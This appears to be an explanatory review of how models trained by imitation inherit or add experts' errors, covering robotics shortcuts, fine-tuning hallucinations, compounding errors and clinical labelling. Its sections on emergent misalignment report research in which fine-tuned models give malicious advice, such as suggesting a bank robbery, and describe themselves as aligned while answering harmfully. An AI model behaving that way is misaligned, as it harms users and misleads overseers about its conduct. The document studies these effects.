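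Xing and colleagues worked out how strong this shortcut is in a simple case. Two equally large datasets have no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, and within each dataset every task is equally likely to go with every viewpoint. Write $u$ for the task and $v$ for the viewpoint. The normalized mutual information $\bar I(u,v)$ is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other. Here it equals

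$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ measures the variety within the datasets (it is the sum of four entropies in bits, for the tasks and the viewpoints in each dataset). With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ falls to 1/3. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula, so a million more recordings of the same kind would leave the shortcut as strong as before.

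A small amount of the right data can help much more. Xing and colleagues trained a model to control a real robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from only one camera position. When they swapped the positions, the model succeeded 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, its success rate rose to 75% and it no longer confused the tasks. But more variety can do harm. In a simulation, success on new combinations fell to zero when they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that more data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation.

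Sometimes removing data is better. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot learned two ways of pulling a book from a shelf, each of which happened to occur more often with a certain background color. The researchers identified the demonstrations causing failures and rebalanced the data, after which the robot succeeded in 84% of trials.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a shortcut that no amount of data can remove. They wanted to improve a robot's existing model by adding a small module that learns corrections from a human operator. If the model proposes moving 5 centimeters and the operator moves 7, the module should learn to add 2. If the module receives the model's proposal as input, however, it can get the right correction by estimating the operator's whole movement from the camera images and subtracting the 5. When the robot adds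 this correction to the proposal, the 5 cancels out, so the small module alone determines the movement.

The existing model placed a pad correctly in 57.5% of simulated trials. Adding a module that received the model's proposal as input lowered success to 40%, even though every correction the module learned from came from a competent operator. Success rose to 95% with a module that did not receive the proposal.

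### What the expert knew and the copy doesn't

A model that copies an expert can also fail because it lacks information the expert had. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) describes a model that learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The drivers react to the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show the lights.

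In the numerical version of this example, the right action depends on both the tail light and what the drone can see, and the expert always chooses correctly. But the drone can't see the tail light, so in its footage the expert seems to accelerate at random half the time, whatever the cars' positions and speeds. A copy that reproduces this pattern perfectly also chooses at random, so it is right half the time. More footage wouldn't help, because the copy already matches everything the footage shows.

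Missing information is harmless if it affects the expert's choice but has no other connection with the result. Suppose a doctor picks whichever of two equally good brands of a drug is closer on the shelf. The records don't mention the shelf, but a model that prescribes each brand as often as the doctor did will get equally good results. Now suppose the doctor chooses between two different drugs by how pale the patient looks, which the records also leave out. If paleness is a sign of severe illness, a model that prescribes each drug as often as the doctor did will give some patients the wrong one.

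Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove a general rule for when a diagram of causes and effects alone guarantees that imitation can work. Let $X$ be the action and $Y$ the result. The copy must be able to observe some set $Z$ of variables such that, among cases with the same $Z$, $X$ and $Y$ are connected only through the effect of $X$ on $Y$. The copy can then match the expert's results by choosing each action with probability $P(x \mid z)$. If no such set exists, the particular numbers in the data may still make imitation possible.

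The model often has only a noisy measurement of what the expert knew. A doctor may judge how ill a patient is at the bedside, while the model sees only vital signs and laboratory values. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) shows that such measurements usually help as long as nothing changes between training and use. But a second hospital may calibrate its devices differently, so the same reading corresponds to a different severity. The model then makes systematic errors that the doctors in the training data didn't make, and more demonstrations don't remove them.

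### Guessing in an expert's tone

Language models can have a similar problem when developers *fine-tune* them, or train them further on a smaller set of examples. A person who writes an example answer about a medieval poet either knows the facts or looks them up. If the model didn't already know them, training still rewards it for stating them confidently and in detail. A few examples teach style much better than they teach facts, so the model may learn to say something plausible whenever it doesn't know. This can happen even if every example is true, so it is a separate problem from models repeating false things that people believe.

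Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using 3,468 crowd-sourced questions with answers written by people who weren't necessarily experts. They split each answer into separate claims, and another model wrote five questions about each claim that required knowledge. Before training, Qwen answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed. The researchers removed the rest from the training answers and replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left.

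The researchers then trained one model on the original answers and another on the edited ones, and checked what each wrote about 500 varied subjects and 500 people with Wikipedia pages.

| | Original answers | Unknown claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Varied subjects: share of claims supported | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| Varied subjects: supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| Varied subjects: refusals | 2 | 55 |
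| Biographies: share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Biographies: supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: refusals | 4 | 252 |

Judging from the figures, unsupported claims on the biographies fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by 2,500. On balance, that is better for a novice who can't check the answers. The balance was worse on the varied subjects, with about 1,300 fewer unsupported claims and 1,900 fewer supported ones. Much of the improvement came from declining to answer, and Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were on subjects where the other model had made things up. The edited answers also made the model refuse some questions it could have answered.

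To check that the unknown claims were responsible, the researchers trained three more models on the same questions with the same number of refusals, varying the proportion of known claims. On the biographies, the share of supported claims fell from 51.8% when all the claims in training were known to 39.5% when half were, and was about the same (39.1%) when none were. The comparison is imperfect because the answers with fewer known claims were also shorter, and it covers only one model and one dataset.

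Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They argue that learning new facts damages the model's memory of similar old ones. They trained a small model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93% and then dropped by about 15 percentage points. There was no such drop when they trained it only on facts it knew.

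They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. Training on a million invented places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic and by at most 4 when they were codes. The model knew nothing about either kind of place, so if it had only been learning to guess, both should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

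The two explanations are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts the model could once recall, while Becker and colleagues also counted false claims about subjects the model may never have learned much about. In both cases, training on true statements can make a model generate false ones that its human teachers never made.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In a task with many steps, a small error can put the model in a situation that the demonstrations don't cover. When a self-driving car drifts toward the edge of the road, its camera produces images that a good driver's recordings rarely include, so the model steers less well and the car drifts further.

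*Safety Meets Speed* (2025) gives the standard bound on this effect, which Ross and Bagnell proved. If $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's expected total cost over a task of $T$ steps and $J(\pi)$ is the copy's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the copy's average error in the situations the expert reaches. To see where the square comes from, suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that at each step on the expert's path the copy has a probability $\epsilon$ of leaving it. In the worst case it never gets back, and every remaining step costs 1. Leaving at the first step then costs $T$, leaving at the second costs $T-1$, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most

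$$\epsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which is never more than $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound allows an extra cost of 0.1 on a task of 10 steps and 10 on a task of 100 steps.

This is a worst case. In many tasks, small errors can be corrected, as when a driver who drifts slightly steers back, which is usually possible. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reviews the theory and reports that, when the model chooses among separate actions, changing the training objective may be enough to stop errors from growing with the length of the task. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially whatever the learning procedure.

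Experiments suggest that errors often compound because of some other problem. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), behavior cloning got much worse on longer tasks when the copy couldn't represent the expert's behavior exactly. In earlier experiments on similar tasks, with copies that could represent it, task length had made little difference. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors mattered most with only 100 demonstrations. With more demonstrations, they mattered less than whether the expert's actions depended on anything beyond the current situation.

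*DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, addresses compounding errors by asking the expert about the situations that the learner gets into. It works as follows:

1. The learner attempts the task, with the expert taking some of the steps at first.
2. The expert says what to do in every situation that comes up, including those that only the learner's mistakes produced.
3. The engineers add these answers to the training data and train the learner again.
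4. They repeat the process, and the expert takes fewer and fewer of the steps.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, explain that DAgger makes the extra error grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. They used it to train small language models to fix software bugs, with a larger model as the expert. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the test problems, compared with 22.9% when it learned only from the larger model's own attempts. With 8 billion parameters, the figures were 29.8% and 23.4%.

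But DAgger doesn't correct the expert's own errors. In the bound, these are part of $J(\pi^*)$, and DAgger reduces only the term after it. If a doctor wrongly believes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, asking the doctor about more pregnant patients will produce more examples of the same mistake. The questions may also introduce new errors by taking the expert into unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) used a language model to correct another model's steps on web tasks, and notes that the corrections can target the wrong step or refer to something the learner never saw.

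### Telling added errors from inherited ones

To identify the errors a model added, researchers need to compare its answers with the expert's and with correct answers from an independent source.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Skill passed on | Error removed |
| **Model wrong** | Error added | Error probably inherited, if the answers match |

Measuring the errors that copying adds requires comparing the model with both the truth and the expert. In an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the expert is wrong on 80 and two models are each wrong on 100. Model A repeats 75 of the expert's errors, removes 5 and adds 25. Model B repeats 10, removes 70 and adds 90. Both models score the same against the truth. Model A disagrees with the expert on 30 cases and Model B on 160, but these counts don't show who was right. Using both comparisons separates the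 added errors from the repeated ones. An expert reviewer could catch the added errors, which number 90 for Model B but only 25 for Model A.

In a task with many steps, the evaluators should let the model attempt the whole task. They can then show the expert the situations the model reached, ask what to do in each, and judge the expert's answers by their results as well.

A model can give the same wrong answer as the expert without having learned it from the expert, because a difficult case can mislead both. Evaluators can test this better by correcting the demonstrations that contain the error and retraining the model. If the error disappears, it probably came from those demonstrations. To check whether copying added an error, evaluators can change a cue the model may be using as a shortcut, such as the camera position, and see whether its answer changes when it shouldn't. They can also give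 the expert only the information the model had. If the expert then makes the same mistake, missing information is a likely cause.

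## What language models learn from flawed text and worked answers

A language model goes through several kinds of training, and human errors can enter at each of them, whereas a self-driving model may learn from a single set of recordings.

| Stage | What the training favors | Human errors that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next word in books, websites, code and other human text | Popular misconceptions, programmers' bugs |
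| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Answers that people or other models wrote as examples | The writers' mistakes |
| Distillation | Another model's outputs | Errors the other model learned from people |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers that earn a reward | Mistakes in the answer key or in the raters' judgments |

In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, software can check the final answer, so the reward doesn't depend on how an expert would solve the problem. For questions without a checkable answer, developers can use a *reward model*, which is trained on people's preferences between answers. If most of those people share a misconception, answers that repeat it can earn a higher reward.

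### Demonstrations as a starting point

Developers of reasoning models usually fine-tune on demonstrations before using reinforcement learning. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested how good the demonstrations have to be. They took about 6,900 worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and inserted six kinds of mistakes, such as multiplying where the solution should divide. Some versions carried the mistake through to a wrong final answer, some ended flawed steps with the correct answer, and some ended correct steps with a wrong answer. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of the data.

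After training on correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of new problems in at least one of two attempts. When every example was corrupted, the average fell to 13.8%, and the worst version solved almost none. Reinforcement learning with correct final answers then raised the average to about 60%, regardless of the share of corrupted examples. Even the worst version finished less than 2 percentage points below the model first trained on correct solutions.

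The demonstrations were still useful. With reinforcement learning alone, the model reached only 35%, but eight three-line examples with nonsense arithmetic, such as "655 + 115 = 26", were enough to raise the final score to 69.3%. Misra and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and that it later learned to get the right answer.

The model could recover because the answers used for the reward were correct. If those answers had come from experts who made the mistakes found in the demonstrations, reinforcement learning would have rewarded those mistakes. The experiment was also limited to one very small model and easy problems.

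Many smaller models learn to reason by imitation. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers fine-tune them on solutions written by a larger model, without any reinforcement learning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, note the growing use of *on-policy distillation*, where the smaller model writes the text and the larger model supplies its own probabilities for each next word. This resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert. In both methods the smaller model learns directly from another model, so a human error reaches it through the larger model.

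### Popular misconceptions and familiar bugs

The best-known evidence that language models repeat common falsehoods comes from TruthfulQA, a test that Lin and colleagues published in 2022. Its questions invite answers based on myths, misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *DISCO* (2025) explains that models asked which company makes the objectively best razor for men often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data. The correct answer is that no razor is objectively best.

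A high score on a test like this doesn't prove that a model has unlearned the myths. If the true answers contain more denials than the false ones, for example, a model can choose correctly from the wording alone. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues by controlling how many negations and hedges the answers contain.

Most newer tests measure whether answers are factual or supported by a source, rather than focusing on popular myths. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined more directly whether models follow familiar associations when they shouldn't. One of their examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which is usually good advice for that distance, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

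On 500 everyday questions of this kind, a Gemini model was wrong 3.6% of the time, a GPT model 8.8%, a Claude model 16.2% and a DeepSeek model 36.4%. Hu and colleagues designed the questions to elicit wrong answers, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. But they show that recent models can still give a common answer when the facts in the question rule it out.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* tested whether learning to predict text favors the truth. The researcher trained models, all tiny by current standards, from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give each solution half the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When all the wrong solutions to a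 type of problem followed the same false rule, the correct solution got 49%, so the model did not favor it. With one false rule, which affected only the first multiplication in a solution, the model did slightly favor the correct solution, giving it 56%.

Code models can copy programmers' mistakes in the same way. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) studied single-statement bugs in code from Codex, the model then behind the coding assistant Copilot, and similar models. The models helped avoid some of these bugs, but they also produced known bugs word for word up to twice as often as the known correct code. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested models on completing code with a history of bugs and again found weaknesses, which varied between constructs such as conditionals and loops. Rewarding a model for programs that pass tests should remove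 some of these bugs, but not the ones the tests miss.

### Worked solutions with wrong answers

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied the errors in their training demonstrations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on about 4,600 long solutions written by another model. Some versions of the data used solutions with wrong final answers, others had digits replaced at random, and others had the steps rearranged.

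| Training examples | Average accuracy on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Training on correct answers improved the model's accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. When all the answers were wrong, the improvement was 3.2 points smaller, a reduction of one third. Putting the steps in the wrong order reduced accuracy more than wrong answers did. Li and colleagues concluded that the model was mainly learning how to organize a long solution, including when to check its work and try another approach.

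Other experiments also indicate that solutions with wrong answers can be worth keeping. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 50 wrong solutions improved a model's reasoning about as much as 50 correct ones. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 available solutions scored 50.0% on a competition mathematics test, while one trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3%. But discarding the wrong solutions also made the training set smaller and removed many of the long attempts at difficult problems.

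A solution can be mostly right even when its final answer is wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) read small samples of solutions by a Gemma model. Six of ten solutions with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of ten with correct answers had fundamentally flawed reasoning.

They then asked the same model for solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that reached the correct answer and trained Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, on the mixtures.

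| Share of completely flawed solutions | Accuracy on competition mathematics |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The untrained model scored 12% with no examples, so training on completely flawed solutions made it worse. But training on the ordinary wrong-answer solutions gave 19%, slightly better than the 17% from correct human-written solutions. Chandra and colleagues say this is partly because a model learns more easily from text in a style like its own. When they trained on human solutions that a model had paraphrased, accuracy rose to 20%.

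Training on wrong answers also hurt performance more when the task required an exact sequence of steps. In a puzzle where the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

The effect of an expert's error therefore depends on where it occurs in the demonstration. A model can still learn to reason well from a doctor who reasons well but makes one calculation error. If the doctor applies the same false rule in every case, however, the model has nothing correct to learn from on that point.

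### Wrong advice that changes unrelated behavior

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for this effect, in which training on bad behavior in a narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others.

Training on wrong advice can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 questions from one area paired with one kind of answer. In every area, models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on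 correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

Models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because obviously wrong advice produced more absurd answers, which the scoring counted as incoherent instead of misaligned. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong health advice with correct advice, 25% wrong advice was enough to cause mild misalignment, whereas insecure code had to make up 75% of the mix.

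Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same areas. For models trained on the harmful medical answers, the range was 21% to 35%.

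The effect depends on how developers train the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping most of what the model had learned. With medical advice, however, the misalignment appeared early, and the researchers couldn't separate it from learning the task. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models trained on bad advice became noticeably misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. But diluting the data this way may hide the problem without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work which found that a diluted model can pass general tests and still misbehave on prompts that resemble its training data.

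A little further training can repair the model. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Asking a model whether it is aligned doesn't reliably detect misalignment. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some models gave harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned.

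### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

These results are consistent with the finding that wrong solutions do little harm. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics problems, while Wang and colleagues looked for malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, and a model could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

The wrong examples also differed in how they were produced. Most of the wrong mathematics solutions were real attempts to solve the problem and had some correct steps, while the wrong advice came from models that had been told to give it. A reader who knows the subject could infer that the writer of the advice was careless or malicious, and a model may make a similar inference. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as material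 for a security course. The code was almost the same, but most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that misalignment from fine-tuning depends on whether the model believes the answers it learns to give. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels from mildly wrong to nonsensical. None had harmful content. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher the less the original model believed the training answers. After training, the models wrote wrong answers but still assigned higher probability to the correct ones on multiple-choice questions.

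Researchers taught models false versions of 12 news facts in two ways, to separate the effect of a claim being false from the effect of the model not believing it. The first method used examples generated under instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The second used examples that described a coherent world in which the false fact was true. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and its models generally believed the false fact more. Under the first method, how strongly a model still believed the true fact correlated at .96 with its misalignment, after excluding one fact that didn't fit the pattern.

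This account implies that developers may miss errors that many experts share. The p-value mistake is common in human text, so a model may well have learned it before fine-tuning begins. Demonstrations that repeat the mistake would then cause no conflict, and the model would give the wrong answer about p-values without any strange behavior elsewhere to alert the developers. An error that contradicts most of the model's training text would be more likely to cause visible problems.

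But disbelief can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 insecure functions from public software. Fewer than 1% of the models' answers were misaligned as long as the models remained coherent. But training on human data made them incoherent after as few as five to ten steps, so this result covers very little training. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that human data could cause emergent misalignment under other conditions.

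Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text related to the misaligned behavior and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did. They note that all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment were written by language models. There is therefore good evidence that deliberately wrong, machine-written advice can change a model's behavior broadly, but little evidence that experts' honest mistakes do.

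### Traits that pass between related models

A model can also pick up something from a demonstrator that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
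4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the lists and ask it for its favorite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million such lists. Another copy of that model trained on them and then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same lists named cats in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

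The mathematics shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both start with settings $\theta_0$, and the trait changes the teacher's settings by a small amount $\delta$. On some set of inputs, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs for a small change in its settings. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its settings change by

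$$\Delta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's settings therefore never move away from the teacher's trait, and they move toward it whenever the trait affects the outputs at all. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. If the two models started from different settings, the same change $\delta$ would generally have a different effect in the student, and the argument would fail.

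In later experiments, closely related models transferred traits most strongly, but a shared starting point wasn't necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of small Pythia models and compared each student with controls whose teachers had no special preference.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
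| Same starting settings, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting settings, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting settings and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The increase is in the probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal. A few students in the last group picked up a strong preference, and one gained 61 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

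Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's settings instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small added module. It also weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they adjusted all the settings, though in a much smaller model.

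Useful skills can pass between models in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), the teacher was a Qwen model trained to count letters, and it scored 95.2% on that task. It then answered 11,000 unrelated requests, and the researchers removed anything about counting or spelling. Training another copy of the original model on these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%.

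None of these experiments shows that a human demonstrator can pass on a trait in the same way. A doctor's brain and a language model don't start from the same settings, so the mathematical argument doesn't apply. People reveal things about themselves through their word choices, and a model can learn those patterns, but this is ordinary learning from evidence in the text. There is no reason to expect a model to pick up a doctor's habit of misreading X-rays from lists of random numbers the doctor wrote.

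Subliminal learning could still spread the doctor's mistake once a first model has learned it. If developers used that model to generate training data for another copy of the same base model, the second model might pick up some of the error even if they removed every example about X-rays. Experiments so far have tested preferences, skills and misbehavior, so it is unknown whether a specific professional mistake would also be passed on.

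## Clinical tools trained on clinicians' decisions and labels

Medicine has some of the best-documented cases of models copying experts' mistakes, because hospitals record doctors' decisions and often what happened to patients afterward. A clinician's judgment can enter a model in three places.

| Where the judgment enters | What the model receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The target | A decision or diagnosis to reproduce | Grades for photographs of the eye |
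| The inputs | Tests and treatments that doctors have already ordered | Early warnings of sepsis |
| The text | Textbooks, guidelines and articles | Chatbots' answers about kidney function |

### An admissions program that copied its selectors

In the 1970s, a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to decide which applicants to interview, intended to save work and make the decisions more consistent. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how he studied the selectors' choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

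The program lowered the chances of women and of people with non-European names, whatever their academic record. Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination. The program had reproduced the selectors' existing bias.

A person wrote these rules by hand, but like the equations fitted to clinicians' ratings, the program removed the selectors' inconsistency and kept their wrong weights. The correlation was high partly because the program had copied the discrimination, so a fair program would probably have had a lower one.

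The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Leaving race out of a modern model's inputs may not stop the model from using it either. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) notes that some AI models can identify a patient's race from chest X-rays in which people see no sign of it.

Comparing St George's with other schools would not have exposed the problem. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, and its record was better than that of most London medical schools. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

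Because the selectors' habits had been written into a program, people could inspect them, which would be much harder with a neural network trained on the same decisions. However, many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew did not report the bias. Two senior lecturers finally told the commission about it in December 1986.

### Majority votes and agreed diagnoses

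Developers usually train diagnostic tools on experts' labels, and often settle disagreements between the experts by a vote. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measures what such a vote misses in diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina.

Three retina specialists each graded 1,813 photographs alone. They then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus, a process called *adjudication*. In the consensus grades, 210 photographs were "moderate" or worse.

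| | Moderate or worse cases found | Other photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists working alone | 74–82% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 0.6% |
| Majority of three other ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 1.9% |
| Trained model | 97.1% | 7.7% |

Taking the specialists' majority vote corrected many individual oversights but still missed 25 of the 210 cases, grading 22 of those 25 as having no retinopathy. When two graders overlook a faint sign, they outvote the one who saw it, but in a discussion that person can point it out.

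Some of the mistakes were systematic. A specialist reviewed the 193 cases where the other ophthalmologists' majority decision differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, accounted for 36% of these cases, and confusion over dust and similar artifacts accounted for 20%. A speck of dust on a camera lens can look like a sign of disease, and it appears in the same place in successive photographs.

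The model learned from more than 1.6 million photographs with unadjudicated labels. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated labels for only 3,737 photographs, to choose settings such as image resolution. They also set the model to flag doubtful cases, so it found more of the disease than the specialists did but raised more false alarms. Across the five-point scale, it agreed with the consensus about as well as an individual specialist did. The model therefore learned much of a specialist's skill from individually unreliable labels.

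Poor labels did more harm when they served as the answer key for testing a model. Krause and colleagues measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Higher image resolution raised the AUC for detecting any retinopathy from 0.952 to 0.984 when the adjudicated grades were the answer key. The same change seemed to add only about 1% when the majority vote was the key, so an engineer who had only the vote might have kept the lower resolution.

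The study doesn't show how much a model gains from *training* on adjudicated labels. The new model's AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.986, against 0.942 for an older one, but it also had more data, sharper images and a different design.

An adjudicated grade can still be wrong, since all three specialists saw the same flat photographs. Diagnosing swelling at the center of the retina generally requires stereoscopic images or a scan that shows depth. The specialists instead looked for fatty deposits near the center, and at first used different rules for how near the deposits had to be. Agreeing on one rule made their labels consistent, but it couldn't show which patients had the swelling.

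A label also leaves out how the expert arrived at it. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed managers at a large US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Every tool had high reported accuracy against expert labels, but none met expectations when the hospital tried it. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish experts' "know-what", the answer they give, from their "know-how", which includes what they do when unsure. A radiologist who sees an ambiguous spot might compare it with last year's scan or phone the patient's doctor. If the label then reads "no tumor", the model learns the answer but not the doubt or the checks. An experienced radiologist can supply these, but a novice may not know they are missing.

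### Predicting from what doctors have already done

Even a model with an accurate target can depend on clinicians' judgment through its inputs. Hospital records contain measurements, such as temperature, but also actions that doctors took because they suspected something. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research on white blood cell counts, which found that patients with abnormal counts were more likely to survive three years than patients whose counts were normal but taken at an unusual time. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient, so the timing of the test can be more informative than the result.

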